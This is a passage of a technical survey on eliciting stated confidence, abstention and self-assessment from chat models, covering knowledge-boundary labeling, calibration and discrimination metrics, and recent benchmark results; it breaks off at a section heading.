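# Asking chat models what they know: stated confidence, examples of "I don't know", and self-assessment before and after answering

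## Which questions a chat model can answer, and how a prompt can ask it

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that replies in text to what a user types. It answers factual questions from what it learned in training, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. One way to tell them apart is to ask the model for a confidence figure along with its answer. A user can also ask beforehand whether the model can answer, ask afterwards whether it is sure, or allow it to reply "I don't know". Researchers have tried all of these prompts since 2020, at first on models that are now outdated. The prompts work in part, but they often give conflicting results. A model's reply to one prompt may indicate that it has an answer, while its reply to another rejects that answer.

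Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. According to *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), this stage typically begins with fine-tuning on sample instructions and replies, followed by optimisation on human feedback and, more recently, on rewards for results that a program can check, such as the correct answer to a maths problem.

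A model's facts seem to come mostly from pre-training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. It learned the new facts far more slowly, and as it learned them, it got more of the old ones wrong. They took this as support for the view that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it learned in pre-training. If so, pre-training largely determines which questions a model can answer, while post-training strongly influences what the model says about which questions it can answer, and the two need not match.

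### The knowledge boundary and the answer key

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer correctly from its training alone, without web searches or documents pasted into the prompt, and the questions it cannot. The boundary differs between models, since a newer model trained on more recent data will answer questions an older one missed. In this literature, "knows" describes a pattern in a model's answers and implies nothing about minds.

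No one can directly observe whether a model knows a fact, and *Hallucination-R1* (2026) calls finding out "inherently difficult". Researchers approximate by having the model answer a set of questions with an answer key, then labeling the questions it gets right "known" and the rest "unknown". This method is easy and common, but it has several flaws.

A right answer may be a guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time. Open questions leave less room for luck, but a model that merely associates pandas with China will correctly name the country whose national animal is the panda, even if it has learned nothing about national animals. A chat model also normally picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time.

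Repeated sampling helps with this. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues put each question to PaLM 2-S in ten prompts, each opening with a different random set of four solved examples. From every prompt they took the answer the model reaches by always choosing the likeliest token, plus 16 answers with some randomness switched on. They then sorted the questions into four grades:

| Grade | Likeliest-token answers | Random answers | Share of questions |
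|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all right | any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some right | any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none right | at least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | none right | none right | 36% |

Two fifths of the questions thus fell between "always" and "never", and grading a single answer to each would have put each one in one group or the other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same scheme and reports a much larger share of facts in the top grade, 46.6%. The share in the middle grades is almost as large as before, with 32.4% of the facts MaybeKnown and 5.3% WeaklyKnown.

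Marking is a separate source of error. The traditional method, exact match, counts an answer as correct only if it appears in the key after a program has stripped capitals, punctuation and articles. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human marking on 301 questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. It lost some marks for long answers that contained the right words, and others because the key was incomplete. For a question about an earlier name of Beijing, the key included "Peking" but not "Jicheng", which is also correct. The size of the error depends on the questions. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that human markers gave five systems between 5 and 20 points more than string matching did on Natural Questions,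 a set of real search queries, but less than 5 points more on the trivia set TriviaQA.

Today another language model usually grades the answers. This was risky in 2023, when InstructGPT accepted 30 answers that Kamalloo's human graders had rejected, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Model graders have since become more consistent. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of their labels. That agreement doesn't guarantee the labels are correct, since both graders can make the same mistake.

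*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which covers 13 models and four benchmarks, found that rephrasing a question changes overall accuracy only modestly, but that the share of individual answers that switch between right and wrong reaches more than 23%. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that only a minority of models kept to one option across six versions of a multiple-choice question. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the other results because their tests compared whole distributions of scores, in which answers that become wrong after rewording can be offset by others that become right. These switches still matter when labelling a particular question.

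How much wording affects the boundary also depends on how the boundary is defined. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a generous definition, in which a fact lies inside the boundary if at least one wording draws the right answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, correctly answered 23.69% of one fact collection with a single wording and 50.00% when success with any paraphrase counted. An algorithm that searched for the most favourable wording raised this to 69.84%. Such a search could put the answer into the prompt, so the researchers also ran it on false "facts". It succeeded on 3.41% of these, against 3.30% for ordinary paraphrases, which suggests that it was not simply supplying the answers. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), distinguishes the outward boundary, which encloses what a model gets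 right under every wording tried, from the parametric boundary, which encloses what at least one possible wording would bring out.

Calderon and colleagues set the strictest test. They sampled eight answers per question and counted a model as knowing a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers were correct on each of four questions, two phrasings in each of two directions. For example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is one direction, and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" is the reverse. They separately tested whether the model could supply the fact when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied 95–98% of the facts this way, but failed the four-question test on 26–34% of facts when they answered at once and on 11–12% when they could write out intermediate reasoning first. Reversed questions caused some of these failures.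 GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

Depending on the labeling rule, anywhere from a twentieth to a third of the same facts could count as "unknown" for a recent model. Even heavy sampling can miss what a model knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three smaller open models. On 9% of the questions the right answer never appeared, although a classifier trained on the model's internal activity ranked it above every wrong candidate. To interpret these experiments, a reader needs to know which rule produced the labels, and whether the model worked under the same conditions when it answered the questions and when researchers asked it about itself. If it could reason at length in only one case, the two results concern different boundaries between known and unknown.

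### Questions that nobody can answer

A model can also fail on a question because the question has no answer. Several well-known datasets test this case, and people often cite them as tests of whether models can identify their own limits.

The best-known dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions is SelfAware, introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. Some lack a scientific consensus (are we alone in the universe?), some ask about the future ("What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?"), and others are matters of taste, philosophical puzzles, or sums with too many unknowns. They added 2,337 answerable questions from three existing datasets. Wikipedia, which models train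 on, covers the answers to these, so the researchers inferred that a model would have the knowledge it needed.

Their own results weaken that inference. On a sample from the set, GPT-4 correctly answered 42.64% of the answerable questions. Even allowing for harsh marking, it probably did not know the answers to many of them. But SelfAware counts every expression of doubt on an answerable question as an error, so a model would lose marks for honestly and accurately saying it did not know an obscure date.

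The two tasks also call for different information. Phrases such as "would you rather" or "in 2050" mark a question as unanswerable, and a model could learn to spot them without any information about what it knows. An obscure trivia question looks just like an easy one, so the wording doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) reflect this difference by writing answerability as $a(x)$, a function of the question $x$ alone, and confidence as $c(x, y)$, which also depends on the model's answer $y$.

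*Abstain-R1* (2026) still reports results on SelfAware, but it counts only the refusals on unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Kirichenko and colleagues use a wider range of six kinds of question that call for abstention, including those with false premises, those with missing context, and "stale" questions, for which the training data is out of date. The 20 models they tested, the newest from early 2025, did reasonably well on questions with no known answer and struggled with the other five kinds. The prompts below mainly concern facts that a particular model never learned. None of the six kinds covers this case, although whether a question is stale does depend on the model.

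### One question, five prompts

One example is the question "panda is a national animal of which country", to which the answer is China. The question and several of the wordings below come from *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024), by Chen, Liang and colleagues.

| Type of prompt | What the prompt contains | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The question, and a request for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct | "China", 95 |
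| Prior self-assessment | "Do you know the answer to the following question honestly?", the question, and an order to reply in one word | Yes / No |
| Posterior self-assessment | The question and the model's own answer, "China", with "Are you sure?" and an order to reply in one word | Sure / Unsure |
| In-context abstention examples | Sample questions, some with their right answers and some marked "Unknown", and then the panda question | "China" / "Unknown" |
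| Instruction to abstain | The question, and a sentence such as: if you do not know the answer, reply "I don't know" | "China" / "I don't know" |

The wording of prompts varies most for stated confidence. The prompt in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip, and 25 a random guess among four options. Other researchers accept a rating or a phrase such as "fairly sure". To make examples of "I don't know", researchers usually take questions the same model has already attempted, keep its correct answers, and replace its wrong ones with "Unknown".

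These prompts test slightly different things. In prior self-assessment, the model predicts whether it can answer before it has produced an answer. In posterior self-assessment, it judges a particular answer, which gives it new evidence and perhaps new pressure to agree. With the last two types, the model does not explicitly assess itself, and must either answer or abstain (decline to answer because it does not know) in a single reply. These differences would hardly matter if a model had full access to its own knowledge boundary. For a question within that boundary, its five replies might be "China" with high confidence, "Yes", "Sure", "China" and "China". For a question beyond it, they would be a low confidence figure, "No", "Unsure", "Unknown" and "I don't know".

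In practice a model may lean towards one reply whatever the question. This is response bias, and a score has to expose it.

### Measures for yes-or-no replies

Suppose the answer key has already split the questions into known and unknown ones. Three figures then summarise a prompt:

$$K_{\text{aware}} = \frac{\text{known questions that the model answers correctly, or claims to know}}{\text{all known questions}}$$

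$$U_{\text{aware}} = \frac{\text{unknown questions that the model admits it cannot answer}}{\text{all unknown questions}}$$

$$S_{\text{aware}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(K_{\text{aware}} + U_{\text{aware}})$$

Papers usually report all three as percentages. When a prompt asks for an answer, a model may correctly answer a question it missed when the researchers sorted the questions into piles. Chen and colleagues count that toward $U_{\text{aware}}$ as well.

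If a model replies "yes" with probability $p$ regardless of the question, it is expected to claim a share $p$ of the known questions and admit a share $1-p$ of the unknown ones. Its expected average is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}(p + 1 - p) = 50\%$ for every $p$, whether it always says "yes", always says "no" or flips a coin. Only replies that differ between known and unknown questions can raise the expected score. However, $S_{\text{aware}}$ weighs the two groups equally even if one holds 950 questions and the other 50, which may not match what a user cares about.

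Other papers borrow measures from information retrieval. Recall is how often the model abstains when it should, precision is how often its abstentions are correct, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Yin, Sun and colleagues used F1 for SelfAware and reported 75.47% for GPT-4 and 84.93% for two human volunteers. Unlike the average, F1 favors always abstaining over always answering. A program that replied "unknown" to all 3,369 SelfAware questions would have 100% recall and 30.6% precision, for an F1 of 46.9%, while a program that always answered would score zero.

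### Measures for stated confidence

Stated probabilities give more information than a yes, and they should have two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are right, so about 70% of all answers given at 70% should be correct. They discriminate if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever their overall level.

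Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ answers into $B$ bins by stated probability, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin it compares the mean stated probability $\bar{p}_b$ with the share of right answers $\bar{y}_b$, then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

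$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Zero is perfect. The result can shift with the number of bins, which is one reason ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the mean squared distance between probability and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is also better, and stating an honest probability gives the lowest expected score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score for stating $p$ is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. A random guess among four options, with an honest stated confidence of 25%, has an expected score of 0.1875, which is a natural baseline for multiple-choice tests.

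AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It has a simpler reading than its name suggests: pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. For a set $R$ of right answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\left(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

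where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one 0.5. Since only the order counts, the same formula can score any numerical signal, including token probability, the probability a model assigns to the pieces of text that make up its answer. *Inside-Out* builds its definition of knowledge on a close relative: the share of pairs in which a right answer outranks a wrong one, with both candidates answering the same question. AUROC as used for stated confidence compares answers to different questions.

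### An invented example

In this invented example, a model answers ten questions, six correctly and four wrongly, so six count as known and four as unknown. When asked beforehand "do you know the answer?", it replies "yes" all ten times. Its $K_{\text{aware}}$ is 6/6, or 100, and its $U_{\text{aware}}$ is 0/4, or 0, so the average is 50. If it had answered nine correctly, "yes" would have been the right reply nine times out of ten, but the average would still be 50.

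Now let three invented models, each with the same six right and four wrong answers, state a confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The model whose stated confidence is always 90% is overconfident by 30 points, and its figure has no discrimination because right and wrong answers get the same value. The 60% model is not overconfident, but its figure is just as useless for picking out mistakes. The last model has the worst calibration error of the three, yet its figures separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. With five bins instead of ten, its 85s and 95s would share a bin and its expected calibration error (ECE) would fall to 0.31, even with identical replies. The Brier score, which combines calibration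 and discrimination, ranks the 60% model first.

The last model is the best of the three for someone who wants a model to abstain when it does not know. Replacing every answer with a stated confidence below 90% with "I don't know" gives it an average of 100, while no cut-off raises either of the other two above 50. But a user has to find that cut-off using questions with known answers, because a stated confidence of 85% is not enough on its own to tell that this model's answer is wrong.

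## Confidence stated along with the answer

The most direct way to get a confidence figure is to ask for it and the answer in the same message. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, for example, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) told models to "provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 and without further comment. Such a prompt requires no extra training or access to the model's inner workings, so it works even on chat models whose makers don't release token probabilities.

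In one variant, the model chooses a phrase from a fixed list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which researchers then convert into a number. Tian and colleagues took their conversions from a survey in which 123 people assigned probabilities to such phrases. In another, the model gives several ranked guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers keep only the most likely one. That idea comes from psychology experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives. In a third, the model reasons step by step before it answers. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) also asked for a confidence in every step and multiplied the figures together. Five steps at 95% each give an overall confidence of 77%, so a long chain lowers the result even when confidence in each step is high.

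### Early experiments, 2022 and 2023

GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, gave poorly calibrated confidence figures when asked for them. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned it to give better calibrated ones on arithmetic questions. Each training example held a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label. Nobody can observe the chance that a single answer is right, so they used GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question as the label. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, every answer of that type was labeled 19%. This is crude, since "10 × 10 = 100" would get a low label if GPT-3 did poorly on two-digit multiplication overall.

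The roughly 10,000 training examples covered only addition, subtraction and similar tasks. When Lin and colleagues tested the model on other kinds of question, its skill at stating probabilities carried over to questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, but hardly at all to multiplication and division. On the questions with many right answers, its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for a fixed probability chosen on the training data and 0.37 for GPT-3's token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the stated probabilities scored 0.155, no better than the fixed probability (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104).

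Lin and colleagues also trained a version that used five words in place of numbers. Meaningless labels such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better than "low" and "high", which suggests that the model learned the labels as a code and got little help from the ordinary meaning of the words. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-3 came close to the fine-tuned model when its prompt included 50 solved examples. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 already held relevant information, because 50 examples cover only a small fraction of the possible questions. However, in this test they averaged the five most likely confidence tokens, weighted by probability, so the result makes GPT-3 look better than the replies a user would see.

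A year later, chat models would state a usable probability on request. Tian and colleagues tested five of them on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite popular misconceptions. As a comparison, they drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as an estimate of the model's own probability. These are the calibration errors for GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT:

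| Source of the confidence figure | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| A phrase, converted with the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| A phrase, converted with values fitted to the data | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

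Asking for one probability roughly halved the error on TriviaQA but made little difference on the two harder datasets, where most of the gain came from asking for four guesses. Listing several guesses probably helps because the model has to divide the probability among them. The pattern was similar for GPT-4 and less consistent for Llama 2. Reasoning step by step did not noticeably improve calibration.

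The ranking of answers by confidence improved much less than the level of confidence. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by sorting answers from most to least confident and averaging the accuracy as they included more answers. With a single guess, GPT-3.5's score barely changed on TriviaQA (0.869 to 0.879) and SciQ (0.752 to 0.744) but rose on TruthfulQA (0.418 to 0.545). Claude 1's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.915 to 0.839.

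Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same year. They tested five models on eight datasets, mostly of reasoning, including arithmetic, dates, object counting and professional law. When simply asked for an answer and a confidence, the models had average calibration errors from 0.52 (GPT-3) to 0.18 (GPT-4), and average AUROCs from 0.51, which is close to random, to 0.63. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answer was right. In one case, GPT-4 reasoned through a set of school maths problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was fairly low, at 0.064, but because its confidence never varied, it could not be used to identify the mistakes.

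The measurements in these two papers conflict much less than the opposite claims people cite them for. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence is better than another estimate from the same model, and it can be better while still being bad. The errors they reported for GPT-3.5 on SciQ and TruthfulQA, 0.23 and 0.39, fall within the range of 0.22 to 0.66 that Xiong and colleagues found for the same model. The comparison is loose, because Tian and colleagues don't make clear whether they squared the gaps. Their good results came largely from TriviaQA, where high confidence was usually justified. Xiong and colleagues also put more weight on discrimination, where stated confidence did poorly.

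The papers agree that asking for several guesses helps. In Xiong and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, asking for ranked guesses gave an average error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.25 and 0.56 when the model reasoned first. Reasoning first reduced overconfidence in some of their tasks, but this seems to be because accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed at 80–100%. That would explain why it helped little in Tian and colleagues' tests, where the questions mostly test recall.

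### ConfidenceBench

All of those models are now obsolete. The fullest recent test is ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, for which ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The first author wrote every question by hand, and the set remains private so that no model can train on it. It contains 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
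- calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option
- word look-up, such as the fifth word of a given chapter of a Harry Potter book
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and exactly one minute per question. The last column of the table below is calculated from each accuracy $a$. It shows the Brier score, $a(1-a)$, that the same answers would earn if each had a stated confidence of $a$.

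| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant, honest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
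| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best two models scored 0.103, far better than the 0.1875 of a random guesser who always states 25%. Five models did worse than that guesser, but it is an odd baseline. The invented model that always stated 60%, and was right that often, would score 0.24 and lose to the guesser, despite being just as well calibrated and much more accurate. The last column is a fairer standard. By that measure, the confidence figures from Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash conveyed some information, those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4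 were about as useful as a constant, and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were clearly worse than a constant. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and accuracy barely rose with them.

Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence values, and its answers were right more often as its stated confidence rose. The volunteer got fewer questions right than either of the two leading models but nearly matched their Brier scores, so the volunteer's score depended more on well-judged confidence. However, one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people, and a minute with a search engine is an unusual condition.

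On the unknowable questions, the better models were underconfident. They typically stated 25%, the figure the prompt suggests for a guess among four options, but chose the right option far more often than that. Presumably some options were more likely than others even for someone who had never seen the kiosk. If so, a stated 25% correctly marks the answer as a guess but understates its chance of being right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses, and it probably is, but the prompt's example may have caused some of it here.

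Within a family, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones. More reasoning also seemed to help GPT-5, up to a point. Its Low setting scored 0.141, and the difference between Standard and High is within run-to-run variation. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite did worse than Google's previous generation. Some models refused to answer, mostly to avoid reproducing words from copyrighted books. The benchmark scores a refusal as a random answer at 25%.

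### Harder questions and later models

A good result on one set of questions may not hold on another. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many disciplines, for which Scale AI publishes a calibration error based on stated confidence. It is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}$$

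The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% of the questions correctly with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly with an error of 46%. These two models did best on ConfidenceBench, where their ECE was below 9%. GPT-5 Pro had an error of 49% on the exam, and weaker models had errors of up to 83%. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. But mistakes in two subjects are unlikely to account for gaps of 50 points. It seems more likely that stated confidence fell much less than accuracy as the questions got harder. A later model that answers more of the exam correctly will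 therefore have a smaller calibration error even if it states the same confidence as its predecessors.

Figures for models from the second half of 2026 are scarce, and the most detailed come from a different kind of task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each, and state a confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of 98.5, and got 82.9% right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was more discriminating:

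| Stated confidence of Fable 5 | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 97 | 94.8% |
| 80–89 | 20 | 65% |
| 60–79 | 5 | 80% |
| below 60 | 1 | 100% |

If answers in the same row count as ties, these numbers give an AUROC of about 0.72. The test measures how well models find and combine evidence, so it is weak evidence of where their knowledge ends. Its automatic grader rejected some right answers in unexpected forms, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". This makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Across all six models that Sánchez tested with irrelevant documents added to the folder, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

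### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Models asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 use very few of the available values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on SST-2, a standard sentiment classification dataset, and that more than half of its replies were exactly 95%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in six models across general knowledge, school maths and TruthfulQA. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often stated 95, and was right in 85% of those cases.

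Even so, AUROC in this experiment ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. A few confidence values can separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well if the model uses the lower values mainly when it is wrong.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale, in March 2026. Their prompt asked for a whole number between two limits, explaining that the lower meant no confidence and the upper absolute certainty, and they converted every reply to a range from 0 to 1. To measure discrimination they used meta-d′, an index from psychology. It takes the share $H$ of right answers and the share $F$ of wrong answers whose confidence exceeds some cut-off, and compares them on the scale of the normal distribution:

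$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones exceed the cut-off, meta-d′ is 0.84 + 0.52, or about 1.37. If the shares are equal, meta-d′ is zero. Dividing meta-d′ by a related measure of task performance gives an efficiency ratio, which is 1 when the confidence figures capture all the available information.

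| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 20–100 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 60–100 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 0–97 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 3–38 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The scale from 0 to 20 worked best for every model. The models used only 15 to 28 different values on the standard scale, so a choice of 21 restricts them little. The gain is small for GPT-5.2 and larger for weaker models. In follow-up tests on one dataset, it persisted despite changes in wording and in the randomness of the replies.

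Models strongly favor round numbers even when the confidence scale has unusual endpoints. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the replies, though only about a fifth of the whole numbers in that range are multiples of five. Between 9% and 21% of the replies fell clearly outside the permitted range. Changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–97 slightly reduced every model's efficiency, perhaps because 100 was no longer available.

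The drop on the scale from 60 to 100 is harder to interpret. Models' replies did not spread out over the new range, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's replies fell within about 3% of it. But part of the drop could come from converting replies to a scale from 0 to 1. A reply of 95 converts to 0.95 on the standard scale and 0.875 on this one, so it passes a cut-off of 0.9 only on the standard scale. A model that gave the same replies on both scales would rank its answers identically but could get a different meta-d′.

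### Small models at the ceiling

Small models' stated confidence can cluster so tightly that it hardly varies. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The model stated a confidence at or near the maximum in 97.7% of its replies, but 57.2% of its answers were right. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, meaning the scale can't show differences because nearly all scores are at the top. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities on the same questions.

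Cacioli tried to correct this with training. For each of 2,000 other questions, he drew ten answers and converted the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His first, preregistered attempt kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training on falsehoods. That removed nearly all the low targets, leaving the model few examples of when to be unsure, and AUROC fell to 0.509. The second attempt kept all the questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so practising the format alone was not enough.

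The trained model almost always stated one of two confidence values. It stated 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right, and 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli presents the second attempt as exploratory because he designed it after seeing the first one fail.

Small models trained to reason at length have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three of them stated less than 50% in under 5% of their replies to maths problems, with high values dominating for wrong answers too. One apparent remedy is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ for the stated confidence, a typical reward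 is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A wrong answer receives a reward of −1 if the model states 100% confidence and 0 if it states 0%. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its usual confidence levels to match its average accuracy, without getting better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

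Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can only learn from replies it produces. Suppose it states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, this value has an expected reward $u_i$, and the average reward over all values is $J$. The training signal for $c_i$ is then $\pi_i(u_i - J)$. If the model states 20% once in a thousand replies, even a large advantage for that value is multiplied by a thousandth. They therefore fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning, using confidence targets spread over the whole scale. Each target was the average of the model's success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer, so on a question it solves 60% of the time, a right answer gets 80% and a wrong one 30%. After this stage, five reinforcement learning methods improved both calibration and discrimination.

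### What fitting on labelled answers can mend

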